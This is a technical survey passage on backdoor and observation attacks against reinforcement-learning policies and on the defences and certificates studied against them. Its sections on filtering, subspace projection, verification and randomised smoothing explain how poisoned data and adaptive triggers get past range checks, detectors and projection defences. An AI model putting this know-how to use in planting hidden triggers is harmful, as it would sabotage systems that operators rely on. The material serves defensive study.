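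Rathbun and colleagues' attack, Q-Incept, passes the range check on every record because it keeps all altered rewards within the permitted range. The check does stop a simpler attack in the paper's small example. There, the attacker's target action ends the episode with no reward, while the alternative earns 1 at every later step, which is worth 99 with γ = 0.99. An attacker who changes only rewards, and keeps them between 0 and 1, can make the target action look worth at most 1, so the attack fails. Q-Incept also changes recorded actions, which makes the target action look worth 100. The check is therefore effective only if the attacker leaves the actions unchanged.

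Rathbun's group tested Q-Incept against two older attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and limited all three to rewards within the permitted range. With 0.3 per cent of time steps poisoned, agents trained under Q-Incept took the attacker's action every time they observed the trigger in Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman. The older attacks succeeded between 0 and 56 per cent of the time in these games.

Removing some of the poison may not help much. With only 0.1 per cent of steps poisoned, Q-Incept succeeded 100 per cent of the time in Q*bert, 90 per cent in Frogger and 60 per cent in Pacman. If 0.3 per cent of steps were poisoned and a filter discarded two thirds of them at random, the attack would presumably succeed at about these rates. In Frogger, SleeperNets did better with less poison, succeeding 46 per cent of the time at 0.1 per cent and never at 0.3 per cent. We therefore can't calculate the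 maximum harm from a filter's detection rate.

Detection rates also tend to come from favourable tests. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built a detector that monitors neuron activity in the policy network. In a grid world with lava, it flagged 92 per cent of episodes with a trigger and 3 per cent of those without one. The group tested nine versions of the detector, each with 80 alarm thresholds, and these rates come from the most effective version. A defender who has never seen the trigger could not pick the best version this way. Even at those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 true alarms and 2,997 false ones.

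*PolicyCleanse* concedes that its method is sensitive to adaptive attacks, but considers them impractical because adapting makes the backdoor weaker and easier to notice. That may be true of the adaptations it considered. BehaviorGuard relies on a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues observed that planting a backdoor shifts a policy's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. In the Atari game Breakout, the shift spread the scores out, while in a wrestling game it bunched them together. Nothing guarantees that every backdoor causes a shift, and Yu's group assumes an attacker with full control of training, who could try to train it away.

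Like any search for attacks, a search for triggers can rule out only the sequences it tried. With two possible moves per step, there are about a million sequences of 20 moves and about 10¹⁵ of 50 moves, and Chen and colleagues note that triggers can extend over tens or hundreds of steps. The search can also lead to false accusations against an honest supplier, because it looks for any sequence that leads to a low return. For example, the runner in *Adversarial Policies* fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the runner.

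Each filter also covers only one route of attack. Chen's group cites an attack that edits the weights of a trained network without using any data, so a filter on training data would have nothing to discard.

### A guarantee for triggers in unused directions

A filter would give a bound if someone proved that whatever it lets through can do only limited harm. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for one form of run-time cleaning and a restricted class of triggers.

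A user downloads a policy that may contain a backdoor and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in an environment known to be free of triggers. The user collects n observations from those runs and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the clean observations along them. The user keeps the d directions with the largest variances, which span what the paper calls the safe subspace. A program then projects each new observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it.

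Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 in clean runs. The safe subspace is then the first axis, and projection turns (3, 5) into (3, 0). This removes any trigger in the second number, however large. But if the attacker changes the first number from 3 to 4, the change remains after projection.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Without a trigger, the policy acts optimally.
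- The policy is L-Lipschitz, meaning that if an observation moves by a distance x, the action probabilities change by at most L × x in total.
- Clean observations have bounded components in the discarded directions, and extreme observations are about as rare as under a bell curve.
- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, but the observations it produces must have an average length of at most B.
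- The user knows d, and there is a gap between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded.

Let V* be the value of the best policy without an attack and V′ the value of the cleaned policy under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough clean samples, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

V* − V′ ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(sum of the discarded variances) + ε.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first arises because projection slightly distorts even clean observations, typically by the square root of the discarded variance. This distortion changes the action probabilities by at most L times its size. A wrong action can reduce the return by up to 1/(1 − γ), and summing over all future steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the first term of the bound. The second part is the trigger's effect after an exact projection, which is zero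 because the projection removes the trigger. The third part arises because the user estimates the subspace from samples, and ε accounts for the resulting error.

This guarantee covers attacks nobody has tried, provided they stay within the class. It bounds the harm without limiting the trigger to a small perturbation, and it applies to a fixed policy. However, the discarded variances may have to be very small for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100, while the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L = 1 and the discarded variances add up to 0.0001, the first term alone is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep that term below 10, the discarded variances must add up to less than 0.000001.

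The required number of clean samples is

n ≥ C × d × B²L²K⁴ × (λ₁/g)² × [D + log(2/δ)] / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²],

where D is the number of coordinates in an observation, λ₁ is the largest variance, g is the gap, K describes how rare extreme observations are, and C is a constant. In Breakout the policy receives four images of 84 × 84 pixels, so D is 28,224, and Bharti and colleagues kept about 20,000 directions. If ε is 10, γ is 0.99 and every other factor is as small as 1, the formula asks for about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples. The experiment used fewer than 40,000.

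Cleaning still worked in the experiment, where the group planted backdoors in policies for Breakout and for a version of Boxing in which the agent reads the game's memory. The Breakout trigger was a small square in a corner of the picture, and the Boxing trigger used a byte that is always zero in normal play. With enough clean samples, the cleaned policies scored as well under attack as the original policies did when not attacked. But the theorem gives no useful bound at those sample sizes, so the results are evidence only about these two triggers.

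The user also cannot check the assumption about the trigger's direction. They can estimate variances from clean runs and compute an upper limit on L from the network's weights, but the trigger is unknown until someone uses it.

### Triggers that survive the projection

Vyas and colleagues tested the method in Breakout with a trigger that looks like part of the game, a tile missing from the wall. Normal play never produces that particular gap, but it does remove tiles, so the pixels where they stood vary in clean data and belong to the safe subspace. The method's assumption about the trigger's direction therefore failed, and projection left the trigger in the picture. The policy's return under attack did not recover with any number of clean samples, and changing the number of directions kept made little difference.

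Projection fails here because a subspace that contains a set of observations also contains all their sums and differences, including combinations that never occur in the task. In cart-pole, all four readings vary, so the safe subspace is the entire observation space and projection changes nothing. Discarding a direction would remove some false readings, but it would also remove information the policy needs to balance the pole.

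Rathbun and colleagues tested the same defence against Q-Incept in Q*bert. When the attacker chose a trigger without regard to the defence, the best cut-off for discarding directions reduced the attack's success rate to 18 per cent and preserved a high return. The cleaned image still contained a large visible remnant of the trigger, so part of the trigger must have lain inside the safe subspace. When the attacker chose a trigger with the defence in mind, every cut-off the group tried either let the attack succeed or left the agent unable to play.

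Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, applied the projection to policies with optimised triggers in four control tasks. They report the result as a "balanced utility score", the harmonic mean of the attack's success rate and the agent's normal performance. The projection lowered the score by 2.6 per cent in Acrobot, 5.8 per cent in BipedalWalker, 1.1 per cent in Pendulum and 4.1 per cent in Hopper. Attack success can fall by more than the score does. In BipedalWalker, both components started at about 98 per cent, so if normal performance did not change, attack success fell to about 87 per cent. The defence still failed to stop most of the attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that their triggers use features the policy needs for its task, which the projection has to preserve.

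In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trigger can lie inside the subspace before the defence fails. They used a policy that helps control a mobile phone network. The policy receives 160 numbers: eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps. They kept 20 directions and tested four backdoor attacks, including BadRL. When they confined the triggers to the discarded directions, projection restored all of the lost return for all four attacks. They then let the triggers alter the measurements freely.

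| Attack | Trigger's length outside the safe subspace, as a share of its full length | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The two components of a trigger are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the component of the SleeperNets trigger inside the subspace has √(1 − 0.674²), or 74 per cent, of the trigger's full length. It is longer than the component outside, which has 67.4 per cent. Recovery rises with the share outside the subspace, but four attacks on one policy are too few to locate a threshold. The group also used the distance between an observation and its projection as an alarm, but this did little better than chance for the three attacks that survived.

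Uddin and colleagues cite Bharti's bound for their policy, a deep Q-network with two actions. The policy's action probabilities jump between 0 and 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The theorem's Lipschitz assumption therefore fails even when the trigger lies where the theorem requires.

Uddin's group also tested whether the method needs clean data by estimating the subspace from a sample in which 10 per cent of observations contained triggers. The method could still remove triggers confined to the discarded directions. But recovery for the unrestricted BadRL trigger fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the contaminated sample made the trigger's direction look like normal variation.

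A nonlinear filter did much better on the unrestricted triggers. The group trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and reconstructs it, on normal measurements only. Passing each observation through it recovered between 94.7 and 100 per cent of the lost return. Bharti's proof requires a linear projection, so it does not cover the autoencoder. These four attacks were also not designed to defeat the autoencoder, and the projection had looked strong too until someone designed triggers against it.

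### The loss that no learning algorithm can avoid

A better filter might catch more poisoning, but some is impossible to detect from the data. Theorists study this in linear Markov decision processes, where d numbers describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those numbers. This structure makes learning much easier because the learner has to estimate only a limited set of coefficients. Even so, if an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the records, every learning algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times dε.

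A process with one state and d actions is enough to show why. Each action gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and a long log records each action equally often. If d = 10 and ε = 0.01, each action accounts for a tenth of the log, so an attacker who alters 1 per cent of the log can alter 10 per cent of the records for one action.

Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.5 and every other action except B has a reward of 0. In one possible world, B averages 0.6, and the attacker changes enough of its recorded rewards from 1 to 0 to lower that average to 0.5. In another, B averages 0.4, and the attacker changes enough 0s to 1s to raise it to 0.5. The two logs now differ only by random variation, so more data would not help tell the worlds apart, and any algorithm, with any filter, must treat them alike. Choosing A loses 0.1 per step in the first world, and choosing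 B loses 0.1 per step in the second. Choosing between them at random with equal probability still loses 0.05 per step on average in both.

In general the gap is dε on either side, and the unavoidable worst-case loss is at least dε/2 per step when dε is at most 0.5. An agent that faces the same choice at each of 200 steps would lose at least 10 units of reward in one of the two worlds. The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on one action's records. A larger log does not reduce the loss if the fraction of altered records stays the same.

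The altered records in this example contain only permitted rewards and actions, so a range check would accept them all. Using a clean set to down-weight records could help only because the clean set adds information missing from the log. With enough trusted records of action B, the learner could estimate B's payoff directly. The same ambiguity arises when a poisoned log is used to evaluate a fixed policy, because a policy that always takes B might earn 0.6 or 0.4 per step.

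A limit on the number of altered records can still support a certificate if the training procedure also limits how much each record can affect the trained policy. COPA does this by training separate policies on separate parts of the data and combining their votes, so it does not have to identify the poisoned records.

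## Bounding a network's action at a single step

RADIAL and similar methods use computed limits on a network's outputs as a penalty during training. Once the weights are fixed, the same limits can prove which action a policy will take at one step, whatever permitted observation the attacker substitutes.

### Interval bounds by hand

A ReLU, the most common hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and two actions:

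h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), Q₁ = h₁ + h₂, Q₂ = 0.9.

At x = 0.5, both hidden units output 0.5, so Q₁ is 1 and the policy takes action 1. Suppose an attacker can shift x by up to 0.03.

Interval bound propagation carries a range through the network one layer at a time. Here x lies between 0.47 and 0.53, and so does 1 − x. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Adding the two lower ends gives 0.94 and adding the two upper ends gives 1.06, so 0.94 ≤ Q₁ ≤ 1.06. The lower limit is above 0.9, which proves that the policy takes action 1 for every permitted observation.

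If the attacker can shift x by 0.1, each hidden unit ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the method gives 0.8 ≤ Q₁ ≤ 1.2. The lower limit is below 0.9, so the method can't certify the action. But Q₁ is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x between 0 and 1, and it is larger outside that range, so no shift can change the action. The lower limit is too low because the method adds the two units' smallest outputs as if both could occur at once, although the first unit outputs 0.4 only when x is 0.4 and the second only when x is 0.6. For a shift of up to ε, the lower limit is 1 − 2ε, so the method certifies this network's action only for ε below 0.05.

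The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the rule for a layer of any size in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. If the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, a weight matrix W and bias b turn these into midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The program then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

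The absolute values prevent widths from cancelling, so the ranges tend to widen with each layer. Comparing the final ranges can lose even more precision. If Q₁ = h + 0.2, Q₂ = h and h lies between 0.3 and 0.7, their ranges overlap, although Q₁ always exceeds Q₂ by 0.2. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by bounding the difference between outputs directly. They also found that a network can learn to keep its ranges tight if the training loss rewards it.

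A gradient attack can miss a harmful perturbation that a proof of robustness would have to rule out. In one example, a small image classifier still recognised an eight after an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

### Linear bounds and branching

Linear relaxation avoids the mistake in the addition by keeping each quantity as a function of the input. With a shift of 0.1, both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, so the bound on Q₁ is x + (1 − x), which is exactly 1.

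Approximation becomes necessary when a ReLU's input z can be negative or positive. The ReLU is then called unstable. If z ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU's output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the small network, a shift of up to 1 lets x range from −0.5 to 1.5, which makes both units unstable. If both lower lines use the same slope α, the lower bound on Q₁ is αx + α(1 − x) = α. Fast-Lin, an older method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is 1.5/2 = 0.75 here, so its bound is 0.75 and it fails to certify action 1. Setting α = 1 raises the bound to 1, which is enough to certify the action. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can search for good slopes by gradient ascent, and an imperfect search only makes the bound looser.

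Sometimes no slope is good enough. Suppose the lead of action 1 over action 2 is

0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.1. The best linear bound is −0.15, which uses a slope of 0.5 for the first ReLU and the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the second. Branch-and-bound splits the problem at the second ReLU. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs on and the lead is 0.6. If x is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the lead is at least 0.1. Action 1 is ahead in both branches, which completes the proof.

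Simple bound propagation can't use all the information a split provides. Suppose two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a split has established that x − y ≥ 0. The smallest possible x − y is then 0, but the input ranges alone give −2. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles such constraints with multipliers. In this example, it subtracts β(x − y), with β ≥ 0, from x − y, the quantity being minimised. This never raises the quantity within the branch, so its minimum over all x and y in their ranges is still a valid lower bound for the branch. The bound is −2 with β = 0 and 0 with β = 1.

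The resulting verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, optimises both the slopes and the multipliers. Using the multipliers made branch-and-bound up to a thousand times faster than solving a linear programme for each branch, and the verifier won the 2021 international competition for neural network verification. If it runs out of time, the lowest bound among the remaining branches is still sound. The verifier is also complete if it can split every unstable ReLU.

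### Why exact verification is hard

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes y = ReLU(z) as a choice between two linear cases, y = 0 when z ≤ 0 and y = z when z > 0. Once a program has fixed the case for every ReLU, finding a harmful input is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. But k unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver that proved several properties of networks intended for use aboard aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the solver can often avoid most of them because it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

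No known method avoids exponential growth for every network, because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that 1 − v is the negation of v. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃)

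is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding these outputs gives the number of satisfied clauses. The network's inputs can also be fractions, so the construction needs a test that only 0 and 1 pass. Two ReLUs can compute |v − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at those two values. An efficient program that could always tell whether some permitted input produces specified outputs would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently too.

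Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, added this test to repair the original *Reluplex* proof, whose version accepted every fraction. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard with a single layer and one output. An efficient algorithm exists if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but only because that also limits the number of combinations. Hardness concerns the worst case, and a trained policy with a small ε may have few unstable ReLUs.

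### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

An agent has to act even when it is uncertain, whereas a classifier can flag its answer as uncertain. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule called CARRL for choosing the action. For each action, CARRL computes a lower limit on the Q-value over all states within ε of the reported observation ŝ, which include the true state if the observation is off by at most ε. It then takes the action with the highest limit.

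Suppose a cart-pole network assigns a value of 180 to pushing right and 170 to pushing left for the reported reading. Over all possible true states, the lower limits on these values are 110 for right and 150 for left. An ordinary deep Q-network would push right, but CARRL pushes left because that action has the higher lower limit. If the upper limits are 195 for right and 185 for left, CARRL can also certify that the network's value for pushing left in the unknown true state is at most 195 − 150 = 45 below its highest value for any action.

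CARRL obtains the lower limits from Fast-Lin, which replaces the network with a linear function a·s + c that never exceeds it. If each reading i can be wrong by up to εᵢ, the minimum of this function is

a·ŝ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|aᵢ|.

Each reading has its own εᵢ, so the method can treat a velocity as less certain than a position. In cart-pole, the calculation took 0.68 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.24 for the network alone.

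Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the rule on three tasks. In cart-pole, an attack that shifted every reading by 0.075 reduced the ordinary policy's score from 200 to 105. CARRL scored 200 under the same attack when it allowed for errors of 0.1.

In the collision-avoidance task, a simulated vehicle moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading to avoid another moving agent. The attack altered the other agent's reported position. CARRL had fewer collisions as it allowed for larger errors, but its reward fell sharply once the allowance exceeded about 0.2. At an allowance of 2, the vehicle steered away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Part of this caution came from loose linear bounds. In one example with a large allowance, the lowest Q-value found by sampling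 was 0.3, while the computed lower bound was 0.16. Tighter bounds would not have helped much with small allowances, because a slower linear programming method chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time for errors below 0.1.

In Pong, the attack moved the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL could run the network once for each position where the ball might actually be, so it did not need a relaxation. It recovered much of the lost reward, and did best when the shift it allowed for was about equal to the actual shift. This calculation is exact, but it covers only vertical shifts of the ball in a known direction, not arbitrary changes to the pixels.

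The scores under attack in all three tasks are upper bounds on CARRL's worst-case score, and none of the attacks adapted to CARRL's rule. In cart-pole and collision avoidance, the attack used perturbations designed to mislead an ordinary deep Q-network, and in Pong it always moved the ball down.

CARRL's certificate does not close this gap, because it bounds the network's Q-estimate and not the return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function, but acknowledge that real training will not find it exactly. If the estimates were known to be within some margin of the true values, one could subtract that margin from the lower limits, but nobody knows such a margin for a typical deep Q-network.

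Even with a perfect Q-function, a certified Q-value would not guarantee the reward an agent earns under attack. An optimal Q-value assumes that the agent will see correctly and act optimally from the next step onwards, but the attacker can continue to falsify observations. In the earlier three-state example, the attacker can report any state as any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the better action in each state has an optimal Q-value of 100 and the worse one 99. The true state could be any of the three, so both actions have a lower limit of 99. If CARRL breaks the tie by always staying, an agent that starts in state 1 stays there and earns nothing, despite a certified Q-value of 99 at every step.

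With an exact Q-function, the certified losses bound the return, because the discounted losses add up over time. If each action is certified to be at most c below the best, the total loss is at most c/(1 − γ). In the three-state example c is 1, so the bound allows a loss of 100, which is the whole return.

### From one step to a whole episode

A certificate that an action cannot change is easier to extend over time than a bound on the action's value. Suppose an episode starts from a known state, and both the environment and the policy are deterministic. If the first action is certified, the attacked agent reaches the same second state as the unattacked one. If the second action is also certified, both reach the same third state, and so on. Certificates for every step therefore prove that an attack cannot change the return from that starting state. Zhang and colleagues' result for their Pong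 episodes rests on this reasoning.

One uncertified step can invalidate the guarantee for the rest of the episode, because the attacker may be able to change the action at that step and lead the agent to a state that the original episode never visited. The certificates for later steps apply only to states in the original episode, which the agent may no longer reach. If 99.9 per cent of steps have certificates and uncertified steps occur independently, 82 per cent of 200-step episodes are fully certified, but only 14 per cent of 2,000-step episodes are.

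Certificates for the steps before the first gap can still give a lower bound on the score. If they cover the first 60 steps of a cart-pole episode, the score from that starting position is at least 60, since later rewards cannot be negative. Extending the proof beyond the gap would mean following both possible actions, and k such gaps can lead to 2ᵏ different episodes. The proof also has to be repeated for other starting positions, and random transitions add further branches.

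With continuous actions, the certificate usually limits how far an action can move but does not prove that it stays the same. If every steering command may be off by 0.05 and the errors accumulate, the agent can drift 10 units off course in 200 steps. A policy that is locally robust at every step can still become unsafe over a long episode, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their July 2026 survey.

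### Proofs that follow the dynamics

If the transition rule is known, a program can use closed-loop reachability analysis to track every state the agent might reach. The program starts with a set of states, enlarges it to include every false observation, bounds the policy's actions, and applies the transition rule to obtain the next set. The policy is safe for as long as these sets contain no unsafe states.

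Suppose a vehicle's offset from the centre of its lane is x and its next offset is x′ = x + u. The policy steers by u = −0.5 × (reported x), and the report can be wrong by up to 0.1. Then x′ = 0.5x − 0.5δ, where δ is the error in the report, so a vehicle that starts with x between −1 and 1 is within 0.55 of the centre after one step and within about 0.101 after ten. Interval calculation gives much looser bounds because it adds the ranges of x and u separately, ignoring that the policy steers back towards the centre. Since u lies between −0.55 and 0.55, it puts x′ between −1.55 and 1.55, and after ten steps the range has grown to about ±63.

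Linear bounds preserve this connection, and Marzari and colleagues describe a method that uses them to follow a neural policy over time. The bounds still loosen as the horizon grows. Splitting the starting set tightens them, but the number of pieces can grow quickly.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least 0 only in states that meet the safety requirement, and if h ≥ 0 before a step, then h ≥ 0 after it. If the vehicle has to stay within 1 of the centre, h(x) = 1 − |x| works. From any position in that range, the next distance is at most 0.55, so h stays positive however the attacker alters the reports. Checking a single step from every state with h ≥ 0 therefore covers episodes of any length that start in one of those states.

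The hard part is finding h. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to do this. For each state, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates how far from failure the best possible controller could keep the system. It comes closest to finding the largest possible safe set, but the standard numerical methods need explicit equations of motion and a small number of state variables. A grid with 50 points per variable has 6.25 million points for cart-pole and 312.5 million for the five-variable car in the tutorial's running example. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function. They then have to verify this second network, which raises the same difficulties as verifying the first.

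Many of these methods also add a safety filter, which replaces any proposed action that could lead out of the safe set. The protection applies to the policy and filter together, not to the original policy alone. If the filter reads the same falsified observations as the policy, it also needs a margin for the error in them, or it will check the wrong state.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a program that needs no dynamics model. It switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller that already provably reaches the goal. Under stated assumptions, the combination also provably reaches the goal, but the guarantee does not rule out unsafe states on the way. The method also requires the operator to have such a controller already.

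Camera images complicate certification further, because safety depends on where objects are and not on pixel values. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024) certifies safety directly under perturbed inputs, assuming a deterministic environment and access to the true state during training.

### The tools available in 2026

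Most current tools work on single steps. In the main table of the survey by Marzari and colleagues, only three methods cover longer periods, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. The survey compares single-step tools on small, fully connected ReLU policies for tasks such as cart-pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Exact solvers became slow as the number of properties to check grew. Alpha-beta-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which combine linear bounds with branching, scaled better. Multi-step tools have no standard set of tests, so their speeds are hard to compare.

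Other tools map the states in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. A sampling-based method called RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds to map about 90 per cent of it, with an error of 0.06 per cent. A partial map can show engineers where to retrain a policy, but it isn't a certificate against an attacker, who can aim for the unsafe states it misses. A proof that only a small fraction of permitted observations cause an unsafe action isn't a certificate either, because an attacker does not choose observations at random.

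Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions also depend on an internal state built from past observations. A bound that includes impossible internal states will be too loose, and no efficient test can identify which states are possible. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, pose a different problem because their attention layers, unlike ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear.

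Operators who can't meet these requirements often rely on testing in simulated episodes instead. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), this handles complicated nonlinear systems better than formal verification does, but its conclusions depend heavily on how well the sampled conditions represent those the policy will face.

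## Bounding the total reward of a policy that adds noise to its observations

In randomised smoothing, the agent adds random noise to each observation before its policy uses it, and the certificate is calculated from how often the noisy agent succeeds. Unlike exact verification, this calculation doesn't analyse the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size or type. It also doesn't need a certificate for every step, whereas a chain of single-step certificates fails at the first step without one.

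### Noise on a single input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard result for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an input x, a program makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy. It then runs each copy through the network and returns the most common answer.

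The same procedure could choose one cart-pole action. Suppose the network outputs "right" for 90 per cent of the noisy copies of the true reading x. An attacker who shifts the reading by δ centres the copies on x + δ instead. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the share of "right" outputs can't fall far.

To find out how far, consider every network that answers "right" for 90 per cent of the original cloud, and look for the one that does worst after the shift. Its "right" region has to contain 90 per cent of the original cloud, but it can be made up of the points that lose the most probability when the cloud moves. These are the points where the new density is smallest relative to the old one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that no other region does worse. For a point displaced by z from x, the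 ratio of the two densities is

exp[(2 z·δ − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)],

which depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. A boundary that encloses a share p of the original cloud lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share still enclosed is

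Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and a shift of length 0.1, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or 0.78. "Right" keeps its majority for every shift shorter than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.256 here.

A program has to estimate p from samples, which limits the radius it can certify. Even if 100,000 samples all agree, p might be slightly below 1, and at 99.9 per cent confidence the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. More noise increases the radius but makes the input harder to classify. A network trained on clean inputs may also fail on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one of their classifiers classified 67 per cent of images correctly, and for 49 per cent it was provably correct under any shift of length up to 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

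### Attackers that react to earlier noise

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, applies this idea to whole episodes. At each step, the agent draws one noise vector, adds it to the observation and takes the action that the original policy chooses for the noisy observation. This needs almost no extra computation because the agent doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies.

The classifier proof covers a whole episode, treated as one large input, if the attacker commits to all its changes before the episode starts. In 200 steps of cart-pole with four readings each, the noise forms a single Gaussian vector with 800 coordinates, and the attacker's changes form another vector, of length at most B. We then ask whether the return reaches some threshold, instead of whether the network answers "right".

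But an attacker who watches the agent's actions can learn something about the noise it drew. In a two-step game, for example, suppose the true reading is 0 both times and σ is 1. The agent moves right if its first noisy reading is positive, and left otherwise. It then fails if the second noisy reading is above 1.645 after a move right, or below −1.645 after a move left. Without an attack, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

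An attacker with a budget of 1 can wait to see which way the agent goes, then shift the second reading by 1 towards the dangerous side. This lowers the agent's chance of success to Φ(1.645 − 1), or 0.74. An attacker who had to choose both shifts in advance could lower it only to about 0.85.

Under the reactive attack, the second reading is centred on 1 after a move to the right and on −1 after a move to the left. The classifier proof doesn't apply, because the two readings together no longer follow one shifted Gaussian distribution and the worst region no longer has a flat boundary. Its formula is still correct in this game, where a shift of one σ lowers 0.95 to 0.74. Kumar and colleagues needed a new argument to prove that the formula holds against every reactive attacker in every game.

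### Repairing the proof

For a fixed return threshold, p is a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed policy reaches the threshold when it is not under attack. The proof simplifies the attacker until the argument used for classifiers applies again.

The proof starts by removing any randomness in the attacker's choices. Given the history so far, each permitted change leaves the agent some chance of success, and an attacker who chooses at random leaves it the average of these chances. If one change leaves a chance of 0.6 and another leaves 0.8, tossing a coin between them leaves 0.7, so the attacker does better by always making the first change. Repeating this argument at every step produces an attacker that is at least as harmful and makes no random choices. Each of its changes is a fixed function of the history, which includes earlier noise.

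The next part of the proof moves the whole budget to the start of the episode. Kumar and colleagues first let the attacker use its remaining budget at the last step, which cannot raise the worst-case probability. They then work backwards. Suppose the history up to step j is fixed, and the attacker makes changes of length 0.3 at step j and 0.4 at step j + 1, and none afterwards. The remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian vector, so the worst region again has a flat boundary. Its probability depends on the combined length of the two changes, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and not on their direction. A single change of 0.5 to the first coordinate at step j therefore gives the same worst-case probability. Repeating this merges all the changes into one, which adds B to the first coordinate of the first observation.

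The ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma can now finish the proof. With and without the attack, the noise has the same Gaussian distribution, except that the attack moves its centre by B along one coordinate. The worst region consists of all episodes in which that coordinate is below σΦ⁻¹(p), and the calculation is the same as for a single input. If the smoothed policy reaches the threshold with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack with an episode budget of B,

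probability of reaching the threshold ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof shows that no attacker in any game can do more harm than a first-step attacker does in the game that suits it best. But the first-step attack need not be the strongest one in a given game, as Kumar and colleagues note in the final version of their paper. In Pong, for example, an attacker would do better to wait until the ball is near the paddle.

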